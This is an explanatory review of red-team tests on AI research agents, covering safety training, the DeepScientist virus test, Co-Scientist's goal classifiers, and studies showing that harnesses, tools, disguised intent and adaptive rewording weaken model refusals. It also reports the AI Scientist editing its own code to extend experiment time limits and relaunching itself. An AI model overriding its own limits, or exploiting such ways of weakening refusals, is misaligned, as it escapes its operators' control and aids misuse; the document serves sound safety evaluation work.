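# Do AI research agents refuse to build malicious software? Red-team tests, their results and the limits of safety training

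## Research agents, refusal and red-teaming

An AI research agent is a computer system that carries out research on its own. Given a goal, it reads the literature, proposes an idea, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the result. Part of the agent is a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model such as GPT, Gemini or Claude. The rest is the harness, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory and control software that make the model work as an agent. Without a harness, a model answers a single request and stops. The harness calls the model repeatedly, gives it the results of earlier calls and runs the code the model writes.

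*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines a research agent as any system that picks its own next action within at least one stage of research. The agents that raise the hardest safety questions link several stages. By late 2026 the most advanced of them could go from an idea to a finished manuscript without help. The survey classes nine of the 24 working systems it examined as closed-loop, meaning that results feed into the next experiment.

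These skills are dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones. The oldest protection is safety training, in which developers teach the foundation model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Developers and outside researchers test whether these refusals hold by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do harm.

### One goal, from request to report

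In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a research agent the harmless goal of finding a better way to tell machine-written text from human writing. They built the agent, also called DeepScientist, at Westlake University in China. Other research agents differ in detail but work in much the same order.

The model receives the goal in words, along with the harness's instructions for pursuing it. A refusal is most useful at this point because no work has been done yet and, if the user has been honest, the purpose is clear.

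During the literature search, the model receives papers and code. DeepScientist stores thousands of records, including published work and its own earlier findings. When these exceed what the main model can take in, a separate retrieval model selects the relevant ones. The main model could refuse because of what it reads, but a search on a dangerous subject returns much the same papers that a defender would want.

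**Hypothesis.** From those records the model proposes things to try. DeepScientist produced 2,472 ideas for text detection alone. A model acting as reviewer then gives each idea three scores from 0 to 100, for utility ($v_u$), quality ($v_q$) and exploration value ($v_e$), and the harness picks the idea with the highest weighted sum:

$$w_u v_u + w_q v_q + \kappa v_e$$

The weights $w_u$ and $w_q$ reward ideas that look promising, and $\kappa$ rewards exploration. No term accounts for harm, so the formula would rank a dangerous idea as readily as a safe one. Only the models that write and score the ideas, or an added check, can reject it. A harmful idea can also first appear at this stage, even if the original goal was harmless.

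In the planning stage, the model receives the chosen idea and sets out the experiments. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier research agent of the same name, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, that plans at most five rounds of experiments. A plan has to spell out what the program will do, which gives the model a second good opportunity to consider the program's purpose.

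The model that writes the code receives the plan and the existing files. It may be a different model from the one that accepted the goal. DeepScientist, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Pro for its core reasoning and Claude 4 Opus for writing code. How much the coding model can tell about the purpose depends on what the harness passes to it, and an instruction to change one function in one file gives it little reason to refuse.

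**Experiment.** The harness runs the program. The model cannot refuse during the run because it only receives the results or error messages afterwards. The AI Scientist sends any errors back to its coding assistant, which tries up to four times to fix them.

At the report stage, the model receives notes, results and figures, and writes the paper. DeepScientist developed three successive methods for text detection in two weeks, and the last raised the detector's score from 0.800 to 0.863, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that refused to write the report would withhold the explanation, but the working code would already exist. The reports have become respectable, but no better than that. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three papers from a later AI Scientist to a conference workshop that accepts about 70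 per cent of submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold.

The model can refuse at many points, some much more useful than others. To address this, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, built a research agent with extra checks at four points: the incoming request, the discussion among the agents, the use of tools and the finished paper. They compared it with five existing research agents, two of which screened the incoming request and none of which monitored how the agent used its tools.

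### How safety training produces a refusal

A foundation model first learns to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. It learns to refuse in later training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps of this later training for OpenAI's models.

In the first step, the model learns by imitation. Developers show it a request together with OpenAI's written policy for that kind of request, and record its reasoning and answer. Another model filters out the unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the input and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

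The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many requests, a scoring model rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The older method based the rating on whether the model had correctly refused. It classed every request as either safe, which called for full help, or unsafe, which called for none.

The trouble is that the verdict then hangs on what the user seems to intend. Yuan and colleagues put the same hazardous question to o3, an OpenAI model with this older training, in two wordings. The model answered one in full and refused the other. For GPT-5 OpenAI therefore changed the rating, so that it judges the answer and not the apparent intent behind the request. The reward $r$ is now a product,

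$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures safety, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a request calls for restraint. A complete and dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, and earn 0.1. A refusal that points to a safe alternative might score 0.5 and 1, and earn 0.5, so training pushes the model that way. In a controlled comparison, models with the new training gave safer answers to dual-use requests and did about as well as before on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones.

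This makes refusals harder to count. A model with the newer training may offer a general overview and leave out the operational detail, and a tester has to decide whether to count that as compliance or refusal. Developers also draw the line in different places. Anthropic, for instance, writes in its constitution, which sets out Claude's intended character, that it may give the model supplementary guidance on cybersecurity requests.

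### Refusals, failures and blocks

An agent that produces nothing harmful when given a harmful goal may have tried and failed rather than refused. Research agents often fail at harmless work too. DeepScientist generated roughly 5,000 ideas across three tasks and tested about 1,100, of which 21 led to an advance. Experts who examined 300 of the failed attempts attributed about 60 per cent to implementation errors. An agent with that record would also fail at a good deal of harmful research, even without safety training. In the chemistry tests in *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), one agent failed at 20 of 24 harmful tasks because they lay outside what it could do or had been set up to do. Such failures offer less protection as models improve, because a better model would be just as willing to attempt harmful work and more likely to succeed.

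An apparent refusal may instead be a block by a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes classifiers for dangerous research goals in Google's research agent Co-Scientist. These can stop a project at the goal stage, regardless of how the foundation model would have responded. Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic tells customers in its usage policy that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

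Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer. A low ASR means the system rarely gave harmful answers when it was tested, but researchers can't tell whether safety training was responsible until they separate refusals from failures and blocks. ASR also doesn't measure over-refusal, where a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, so a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, the best possible score.

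### Research framing, and open or concealed intent

A harmful goal can reach a model dressed as research in two quite different ways, and people use the phrase "research framing" for both.

The harness can supply the framing. DeepScientist treats discovery as a search for the method that scores highest on a chosen measure, and it makes whatever the user types the target of that search. It does this on every run, without any trickery, even if the user states a criminal purpose. This is one way a harness might change a model's behavior. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measures such changes by testing the same models with and without a harness.

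The user can also supply the research framing by claiming a scholarly purpose. This requires no harness and can work on an ordinary chatbot. A harness and a user can both supply the framing, but a test in which the harness frames an openly harmful goal as research does not show how the agent would respond to a user who lies about their purpose.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish open from concealed intent in their collection of 240 risky research tasks. In some tasks the user's malice is explicit, while in others the user hides it behind academic, fictional or problem-solving language. The remaining tasks involve no malice, but either a well-meant request has a bad consequence or the work is hazardous in itself. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, add that a user may conceal a harmful aim by dividing it into parts that each look innocent. Research agents routinely divide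 goals into parts themselves, so a coding model may receive only an innocent-looking piece of a harmful project even when the user concealed nothing from the agent as a whole.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models respond when only the intent behind a request changes. It uses 115 sets of requests, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. The right response is full help for the benign version, limited help for the ambiguous one, and a refusal or a safer alternative for the malicious one. The paper reports the overall share of safe answers and the share of tasks on which a model stays safe in all three versions. The second figure is much more informative. For example, one model might give unsafe answers to every version of a third of the tasks, while another gives an unsafe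 answer to exactly one version of every task. Both are safe two thirds of the time, but the first is consistently safe on two thirds of the tasks and the second on none.

The models tested scored lower on consistency than on average safety, and small changes in wording could change the answer to an ambiguous request from safe to unsafe. Models were also less consistent on requests for explanation or troubleshooting than on requests for a plan or procedure, where the danger is easier to see. The tests used single requests to models without a harness, and another AI model graded the answers, so the results do not establish how research agents behave. The troubleshooting result may still be relevant, because a research agent spends much of its time troubleshooting its own code.

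### Malicious software and the 2024 warning

Malicious software is a natural test case for research agents because it consists entirely of code, so an agent can design, write, run and correct it on one computer without a person's help. An agent can also search the literature and propose a toxin, but making it takes materials, equipment and a laboratory. Yamada and colleagues note that The AI Scientist performs only computational experiments. When Weng and colleagues red-teamed DeepScientist, they chose computer viruses as the test case and reported that every model they tried refused.

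Lu and colleagues had drawn the same contrast in August 2024, when they published the first AI Scientist. They warned that people could use such a system for unethical research, and that it could also cause unintended harm. An agent asked to find interesting new materials, and given access to a "cloud lab" where robots carry out experiments, might create a dangerous virus or poison before its overseers could intervene. An agent asked to create new, interesting, functional programs could create malware without any such equipment.

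The warning about unintended harm was based partly on milder problems in the AI Scientist's own runs. In one run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Several times, when an experiment ran over its time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Lu and colleagues had placed few restrictions on the code, and they advised others to run the system in a strict sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the machine, caps its storage and blocks internet access except to one academic search service.

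DeepScientist's coding agent works in a less restrictive sandbox, with full permissions inside it and internet access for finding papers and code. Either kind of sandbox guards against accidents during the research, but does little to stop a user who wants the harmful program and can copy the finished file out. The system depends on a refusal or a block to stop that user.

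## What developers report from red-teaming their own research agents

Before publishing DeepScientist in September 2025, Weng and colleagues tested whether the system would refuse a harmful goal. They describe the test in one paragraph of the paper's ethics statement. They told the system to generate computer viruses and ran it on some of the strongest models of the time, among them Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model identified the task as illegal and harmful, refused it and ended the research cycle on its own. The team concluded that the safety of the underlying models is a "critical defense layer".

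The models did not treat a virus as one more benchmark to beat, at least when the goal was plain, even though DeepScientist searches for higher scores. The finding is limited, but it doesn't depend on one company's methods, because three competing companies trained the three named models.

The red-team runs also seem to have ended in refusals rather than technical failures, although such failures are common. In DeepScientist's ordinary work, the coding agent timed out before finishing about half of its first attempts to implement an idea.

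### Gaps in the account of the virus test

Weng and colleagues don't give the number of runs, so each model may have refused once or fifty times. Repeating the test would have been cheap for a project that spent roughly $100,000. An idea cost about $5 in model fees, so 300 refusals would have cost at most about $1,500 if the models refused before producing any ideas.

The team also doesn't describe how it worded the goal. There are good reasons not to print the wording, but the team could have said whether it named a virus outright, gave a purpose or mentioned a victim. The models identified the task as illegal, so the wording probably made the harm obvious. The team doesn't mention any run in which the user presented the harmful aim as a legitimate one. This omission matters most, because someone who wants a virus and has been refused once will naturally try a different description.

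It is also unclear what starting code, if any, DeepScientist had for the virus project. For each of its three published projects, it started with the code and test scripts of an existing method that the researchers had reproduced by hand. A bare request for a virus is easy to judge, but the same project would look much more like ordinary engineering if it came with a working repository and a score to improve.

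The agent divides its work between a reasoning model and a coding model. If the reasoning model refuses, the coding model never gets a request, so a record of abandoned research cycles is mostly evidence about whichever model receives the goal first. The team doesn't report which model had which role in the virus runs, and the Claude model it names there is a later version than the one that wrote the code for the published projects.

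The ethics statement lacks two comparisons that would have made the result easier to interpret. One is running the test with and without the harness, as *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* did for other agents. The other is giving the agent a legitimate goal from the same field, such as building a better virus detector. If the models had refused that too, they would have been reacting to the request's vocabulary rather than its malicious purpose.

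None of the three named models is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The team may have tried others, since the ethics statement introduces the three names with the word "including". In an appendix, Weng and colleagues suggest that future users save money by running the core of the system on Qwen-3-Next-80B, an open-weight model for which they report no refusal result.

The test also left out novel toxins, which the ethics statement lists alongside malicious software as the main dual-use danger. It covered only computer viruses. Perhaps the team thought toxins less urgent, since elsewhere in the paper it judges pharmaceutical synthesis impractical for a system that fails so often. Still, proposing a toxin on paper takes DeepScientist no more effort than proposing anything else, and a model that refuses to write a virus may not refuse a question about chemistry.

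The team's conclusion is modest, since a "critical defense layer" need not be a sufficient one. The word "layer" suggests that there are others, but the ethics statement describes no screening of goals by DeepScientist itself. Its other precautions concern how the team would release the program.

### The release policy and the license

Weng and colleagues planned to publish the components that generate and test ideas but withhold the "Analyze & Report" module, which runs follow-up experiments and writes the paper. They feared that people would produce large numbers of credible-looking papers that nobody had checked. Withholding the module might have helped with that, but it does nothing to prevent malware, because someone who wants a working virus doesn't need a paper about it.

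The license was to be a modified version of the permissive MIT license, which many programmers use. It would prohibit all use for harmful research and require a human user to supervise the entire process and take full responsibility for the output. The ban would give the developers a legal claim against anyone who broke it, and a university or company would probably comply, but it couldn't stop someone from running the agent. The supervision requirement guards against carelessness, but not against a user who intends to make a virus.

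Weng and colleagues staged the release. At first they offered access only by application on the project's page, "to ensure safety", and then they opened a website and a command-line version to 30 invited users. They left the source code for last, after a period of long-term testing. In a Q&A on the same page, the lead author admitted to being unsure whether the benefits to academia outweighed the risks, and promised to release the code only once it was safe enough.

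Weng and colleagues released version 1.5 on 24 March 2026, and anyone can now install the program with a single command. The project's page carries a badge for the Apache 2.0 license instead of the modified MIT license that the paper had promised. The standard Apache text allows use for any purpose, so the ban on harmful research and the duty to supervise are gone unless the team has added them elsewhere. At least one copy of the project, with the same badge, is on another user's account.

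The function that the developers had withheld from the public is now available too, though perhaps not as the original module. Pkg Stats, a website that catalogs software packages, reproduces their description of version 1.6.0 on its page *@researai/deepscientist*. They call this version "fully open-source" and advertise that it produces figures, reports and paper drafts. They also ask users to cite the paper and disclose meaningful help from AI, but say citation is not a condition of the license.

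Users now pick the model, a change that matters more for refusals. DeepScientist 1.6.0 works with four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and according to Pkg Stats, users can also connect it to Ollama, which runs open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic can block requests sent to their servers or close a user's account, but no outside company sees requests to a local model. DeepScientist also keeps code, drafts and experiments on the user's machine by default. This suits researchers with unpublished ideas, but it also makes the developers unlikely to learn of a user who broke their rules.

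An open-weight model may be good enough for the work. In the Q&A on the earlier page by Weng and colleagues, the lead author put the threshold for truly valuable discoveries at about the level of a mid-2025 Qwen model, which was open-weight.

The team seems to have added no safety evidence since. Weng and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but neither the conference abstract nor the project's descriptions of versions 1.5 and 1.6.0 mention the virus test. The version descriptions don't report a newer test either. The developers' plans include safer default settings, stronger permissions, less fabrication and better auditing, but no tests of refusal. By December 2026 the three named models were more than a year old, and the program around them had changed a good deal.

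### Google's test of incoming goals

Google took a different approach with Co-Scientist, an agent it first described in February 2025. Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experimental plans, and human scientists carry out the experiments. Google relies on the safety training of the underlying model, Gemini, and also screens each research goal with classifiers, which its researchers tested.

The revised version of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a test in which Co-Scientist had to reject dangerous research goals and accept safe ones. The researchers used foundation models to help compile 1,200 adversarial goals of varying complexity across 40 biomedical and scientific topics, and they also compiled slightly more than 2,000 safe goals. They report that the system passed all checks.

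The safe goals are the best part of this design, because they would have shown if the classifier was blocking everything. The account of the DeepScientist virus test includes no comparable check.

The researchers rightly call the analysis preliminary. They don't define a pass. It probably means that the classifiers made no mistake on any of the 3,200 or so goals, but it could also mean that they met a pass mark of 99 per cent. The researchers have kept the goals private because of their sensitivity, but offer them on request. That is a sensible compromise, since a public list of dangerous research goals would be a hazard, but it means most readers can't judge how hard the goals were. A goal that an expert has disguised as routine pharmacology is harder to reject than one that states a criminal purpose. Goals that a foundation model helped to write may also be easy for a foundation model to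 detect.

Google's researchers argue that a model can be a useful critic of requests and answers because judging whether something is dangerous takes less computation than producing it. They add that such critics may disagree with human experts in specialized fields, which is where a research agent works. They don't report whether experts labeled the 3,200 goals.

A test of incoming goals also covers only the start of a project. Co-Scientist then generates hypotheses, compares them in simulated debates, and combines or rewrites the best ones. Its developers acknowledge that a safe goal can lead to an unsafe hypothesis. Co-Scientist therefore reviews each hypothesis for safety and drops those that look unsafe without showing them to the user. Another component monitors the overall direction of the research and alerts the user if it seems to be turning dangerous. This alert helps honest scientists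 but does little to stop a user who intends harm.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* contains no test results for either of these later checks. The published pseudocode shows the agents reviewing hypotheses for novelty and correctness but omits the safety checks, presumably for brevity.

The checks inside a project have to be far more accurate than the initial check on its goal, because they run many times. Suppose that a malicious goal slips through and leads to 100 dangerous hypotheses, and that the hypothesis review catches 99 per cent of dangerous hypotheses. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all 100 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, so it would probably let at least one through.

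Users can also steer a project after its goal has passed screening, by refining the goal, contributing their own hypotheses, giving feedback in conversation or supplying a private collection of papers. The description of the 1,200 goals includes none of these routes, nor does it include a user who splits one project into several innocent-looking goals.

Google's researchers write that in a system with several steps of reasoning, developers must test each component independently, including how it handles unsafe requests, whether the intermediate and final hypotheses are safe, and how accurate the internal filters are. Their own test doesn't meet this standard, because they reported on only one component.

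The Co-Scientist and DeepScientist results can't be pooled because the tests measured different things. Google tested classifiers and didn't measure how Gemini itself would have answered. The DeepScientist virus test measured the models' refusals, and Weng and colleagues mention no classifier. Google's test covered mostly biomedical topics, while the virus test covered malicious software. Both harnesses share a weakness in that neither depends on a particular model. Google ran Co-Scientist on Gemini 2.0 and expects it to improve with newer models, including those of other companies. Anyone who switches models gets the new model's refusals along with its abilities, and would have to test the refusals again.

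### How much a perfect record proves

Both teams reported a perfect score. How reassuring that should be depends partly on how many times they tried.

Suppose that an agent goes along with a harmful goal with probability $p$ on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. Even a rather unsafe agent will sometimes produce a clean record by luck. The usual convention is to ask how large $p$ could be before such luck becomes rarer than one time in twenty. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

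$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With three trials, the bound is about 63 per cent. An agent that complied with 63 per cent of harmful goals would still refuse three in a row about one time in twenty. When $n$ is large, $3/n$ is a simpler approximation of the bound.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
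| 1,200 | 0.25% |

For DeepScientist, $n$ is unknown. If each of the three named models ran once, the upper bound on the failure rate is 63 per cent, a generous figure because it treats three products from three companies as one agent. One refusal from a single model rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the team would have needed 299 refusals in a row from that model.

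Google's 1,200 dangerous goals give a much tighter bound. If a pass meant no errors, the upper bound on the rate of missed dangerous goals is 0.25 per cent, and the same formula puts the rate of wrongly blocked safe goals below about 0.15 per cent. But the failure rate could be higher in a single topic, and someone who wants to misuse the system needs only one. If the researchers spread the dangerous goals evenly over the 40 topics, each topic had 30, and a perfect record on 30 goals is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent in that topic.

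The trials may not have been independent, either. Goals that a foundation model helps to write can easily be variations on a few themes, and if the classifiers treat every variation alike, the later ones add no information. In the extreme case, where each topic amounted to a single theme, there would effectively be 40 trials and the bound would rise to about 7 per cent.

At a failure rate of 0.25 per cent, a user who kept submitting new goals would have an even chance of getting one through after about 280 attempts. Google might notice this on Co-Scientist, which logs all activity, but nobody could notice it on a private copy of DeepScientist that runs a local model.

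More trials would not make the test goals more representative. The bound applies to goals like the ones in the test, and it assumes that the testers drew them at random from everything an attacker might try. Neither team did, and nobody could, because no complete list of those goals exists. An attacker looks for goals the testers didn't think of, and learns something from each refusal. A classifier or model that fails on most disguised goals but on no plainly worded ones would get a perfect score on a test with only plain goals, however many trials the test included. The percentages in the table are therefore the best case, because they include only the doubt that would remain if the test goals were perfectly representative.

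### Other developers

Teams can red-team their agents without publishing anything, so it is hard to tell how common such tests are. The published record suggests that they are far from routine. Lu and colleagues warned about malware in 2024, but the precautions they recommended dealt with containing the program while it ran. Three of the five existing agents that Zhu and colleagues examined did not screen requests, so their developers had no screening to test.

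Some developers report risks other than malicious use. Miyai's *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes an agent that tries to improve on one existing paper, and reports risks that came up during development. The abstract covers the dangers of using current systems directly and the areas that still need human expertise, but doesn't mention a test with malicious goals. Weng and colleagues had a similar emphasis when they released the components that write code but withheld the module that writes papers. Developers of research agents are researchers, and many of the harms they discuss are harms to research, such as fabricated results and journals full of unchecked papers.

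Developers don't seem to compete on safeguards either. In a table that Pkg Stats reproduces, the makers of DeepScientist compare it with 13 other research systems. The columns cover features such as working from end to end, drawing figures and answering reviewers, but none covers refusals or any other protection against misuse. The table is advertising, so it proves little about what the other teams have tested privately. Twelve of the 13 competitors are open-source, so a person who objected to one system's license could install another.

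Developers also decide whether to publish what they find. A team whose agent had written a working virus would have strong reasons, some of them responsible, to fix the problem first or say nothing. Developers' published tests would therefore be likely to show perfect scores even if their agents often failed. Researchers who did not build the agent have less reason to hold back a bad result.

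## Comparing models with the research agents built on them

A developer can put a model in a harness without changing the model. The model's refusals might carry over intact, but the only way to find out is to test it both alone and in the harness. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) made this comparison for five harnesses built for scientific work. Some harnesses made a model far more likely to give harmful answers, while others made almost no difference. The same harness could have either effect, depending on the model.

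### The same model tested twice

The five harnesses were CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, STELLA, Biomni and DrugAgent, all for chemistry, biomedicine or drug discovery. The researchers ran each one with four OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna, for a total of 20 agents.

Every system received the same 50 requests from SafeSciBench, a collection of questions for testing safety in science. Each request is for a chemical change that would make a compound more harmful. The harmful intent is obvious. A useful answer requires knowledge of chemistry, so testers can tell a useful answer from an empty one.

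The researchers presented the requests in four ways. In the direct condition, they sent the requests as written, and in two others they used fixed rewordings. In the adaptive condition, the wording changed in response to the system's earlier answers. Three AI judges, all running on GPT-5.5, decided which answers were harmful.

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR) with the harness minus the ASR without it:

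$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{harness}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{model alone}}$$

If a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of requests on its own and 30 per cent in a harness, the difference is 20 percentage points. A negative difference means the harness made the system safer. An agent's attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't measure the harness's effect, because a high rate might come from a model that was already unsafe.

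For the direct requests and the fixed rewordings, the researchers sent each request three times and counted a success if at least one of the three answers was harmful. That is realistic, since a user can ask again, but it gives higher figures than a single try. If the chance of a harmful answer is 7 per cent per try, the chance of at least one in three tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^3 \approx 0.20$$

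or about 20 per cent. The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which was not the case here. GPT-5.2 in ChemToolAgent gave harmful answers on 15.3 per cent of direct tries. With equal chances, that would have meant at least one harmful answer for about 39 per cent of requests, but the actual figure was 20 per cent. The same few requests must have succeeded repeatedly while most never did.

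### Direct requests

The table shows how many of the 50 direct requests obtained at least one harmful answer in three tries, as a percentage.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

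On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one of 50 undisguised requests. It gave harmful answers to 10 in ChemToolAgent, 12 in Biomni and 36 in DrugAgent. With STELLA, the rate of harmful answers stayed the same or fell slightly for all four models, and GPT-6-Luna's rate did not rise in any harness. One request changes the rate by two percentage points, so the small rises with CACTUS and the small falls with STELLA could easily be due to chance.

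Lee, Sriram and Erichson gave the systems 50 difficult science questions with no harmful content, to check whether a harness that makes a model better at chemistry also makes its harmful answers better. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score from 62 to 76 per cent without increasing its ASR, so a harness can improve a model's ability without weakening its refusals. DrugAgent lowered the score to 28 per cent and raised the ASR to 72 per cent. Since DrugAgent got most of the science questions wrong, its harmful answers may also have been wrong, but no chemist checked them.

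The researchers also counted explicit refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. GPT-5.2 refused 98.7 per cent of direct requests when used alone and 18.7 per cent as part of DrugAgent, so the rise in harmful answers came with a sharp fall in refusals.

GPT-6-Luna's results are harder to interpret. On its own, the model refused only 46 per cent of direct requests, yet fewer than 3 per cent of its answers were harmful. In DrugAgent it refused 8.7 per cent, and barely 1 per cent of its answers were harmful. Most of the remaining answers may have been the safe, partial kind that OpenAI's newer training rewards, or the model may have tried to help and failed. The phrase search may also have missed some refusals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that detecting refusals by keyword instead of with an AI judge would have changed four of five findings and reversed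 some of them.

### Adaptive requests

The harnesses made a much larger difference when the requests adapted to the answers.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |

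GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2 per cent alone to between 38 and 60 per cent in the five harnesses, and GPT-6-Luna's rose from 2 per cent to between 8 and 30 per cent. STELLA added 52 percentage points to GPT-5.5's rate but had looked harmless with direct requests, so a developer who tested it only with those would have missed the increase.

The difference between a model's rate and an agent's can mislead without the original rates. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's adaptive rate by only two points, but the model alone had already given harmful answers to 56 per cent of the requests. CACTUS lowered the same model's rate by 20 points, so a harness can also reduce harmful answers.

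The adaptive condition isn't a worst case, either. In DrugAgent, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both gave harmful answers to more requests when the researchers asked directly than in the adaptive condition. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the direct count covers three separate tries and the adaptive count covers the three best attempts from a single search.

The researchers ran the adaptive search only once for each system because of the cost, so it is not known how much a second run would differ. With 50 requests, an observed rate of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 46 to 72 per cent, even before allowing for variation between runs. That range is too wide to rank the harnesses, though the gap between 2 and 60 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

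The judging is a bigger worry because GPT-5.5 graded every answer, including its own. The researchers call for experts to assess whether harmful answers are correct. The study also covers only one company's models and one subject. A harness that weakens refusals about chemistry might have a smaller or larger effect on refusals about malicious software.

Gringras's study is some evidence against the idea that harnesses generally make models behave worse. It tested six models from several companies on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses. On average, two of the harnesses changed the scores by less than two percentage points. The third lowered them by 7.3 points, partly because it split up multiple-choice questions and dropped the answer options, so the models were answering a different kind of question.

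The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and over-refusal. None measured help with harmful requests, so the results don't contradict the chemistry findings. Gringras also found large changes in opposite directions that didn't show in the averages. In the third harness, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the flattery benchmark and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

### What in a harness could weaken refusals

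The change could come from a harness's instructions, added background material, repeated calls or tools. Lee, Sriram and Erichson switched off parts of two harnesses and repeated the adaptive test, but they did not isolate the causes. With GPT-5.5, STELLA's rate fell from 54 to 52 per cent without its external tools and rose to 56 per cent without its memory. Biomni's rose from 56 to 60 per cent without tools. With GPT-6-Luna, no change exceeded six points in either direction.

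Whatever weakened the refusals in these two harnesses therefore mostly remained after the researchers removed the tools or the memory. They treat the test as exploratory because the parts of a harness depend on one another. For example, STELLA needs its code interpreter to produce its final answer, so the researchers left it in place.

Other researchers have added such components one at a time, though to different kinds of agent. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, started with GPT-4o without a harness, which refused all their harmful requests outright. Outright refusals fell to 93.3 per cent when they put the user's goal into the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions. The rate fell to 73.3 per cent when they also had the model choose its actions one step at a time, and to 53.3 per cent when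 they added a running record of its actions and the web pages it had seen.

The harness also paraphrased the user's goal before passing it on. When Chiang and colleagues removed that step, outright refusals rose by 13.3 percentage points. A paraphrase meant to make a goal clearer for an agent can easily lose the words that showed the user's purpose. However, the team tested only ten requests, three times each, so the increase amounts to four answers.

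The same experiment shows that an agent can appear safe only because it is unable to complete the task. When the team moved the agent from mock websites to real ones, outright refusals fell to 10 per cent, but the share of harmful tasks it completed also fell, from 33.3 to 3.3 per cent, because real pages were too complicated for it.

Simply having tools available may make models less likely to refuse. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under increasingly agent-like conditions. Instructions written for an agent had little effect on their own. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 per cent of requests in ordinary conversation and 96 per cent with such instructions. Once it could also see the relevant tools, it refused at most 55 per cent, even when told to reply in words.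 When told to use the tools, it refused 10 per cent. Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 16 to 84 percentage points overall.

Rodríguez and colleagues then examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a request. They could tell from these numbers whether a request was harmful, whether or not the model had tools. With tools, the signal of harm had to be considerably stronger before the model refused than it did without them, so harmful requests led to refusal less often.

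That seems hard to reconcile with the small effect of switching off tools in STELLA and Biomni. One possible explanation is that working in a loop matters more than what the tools do. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that accept images, with and without tools for examining them. The rate of failure to refuse was higher with tools for all 11 models, by 5.7 points on average. The team then replaced a working zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rates with the two tools were almost the same, at 34.0 and 34.2 per cent. The models gained no information from the fake tool, so calling it seems to have mattered more than the result.

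Repeated tool calls also push the original request further back in the model's context. Takehi and colleagues found that, among requests the models had refused without tools, failures became more common with each additional tool call. This is only suggestive, because a model that was already likely to help would probably call tools more often. In a more convincing test, the team repeated the user's request just before the final answer, and every model they tested refused more often. Harness developers could easily repeat the request in the same way.

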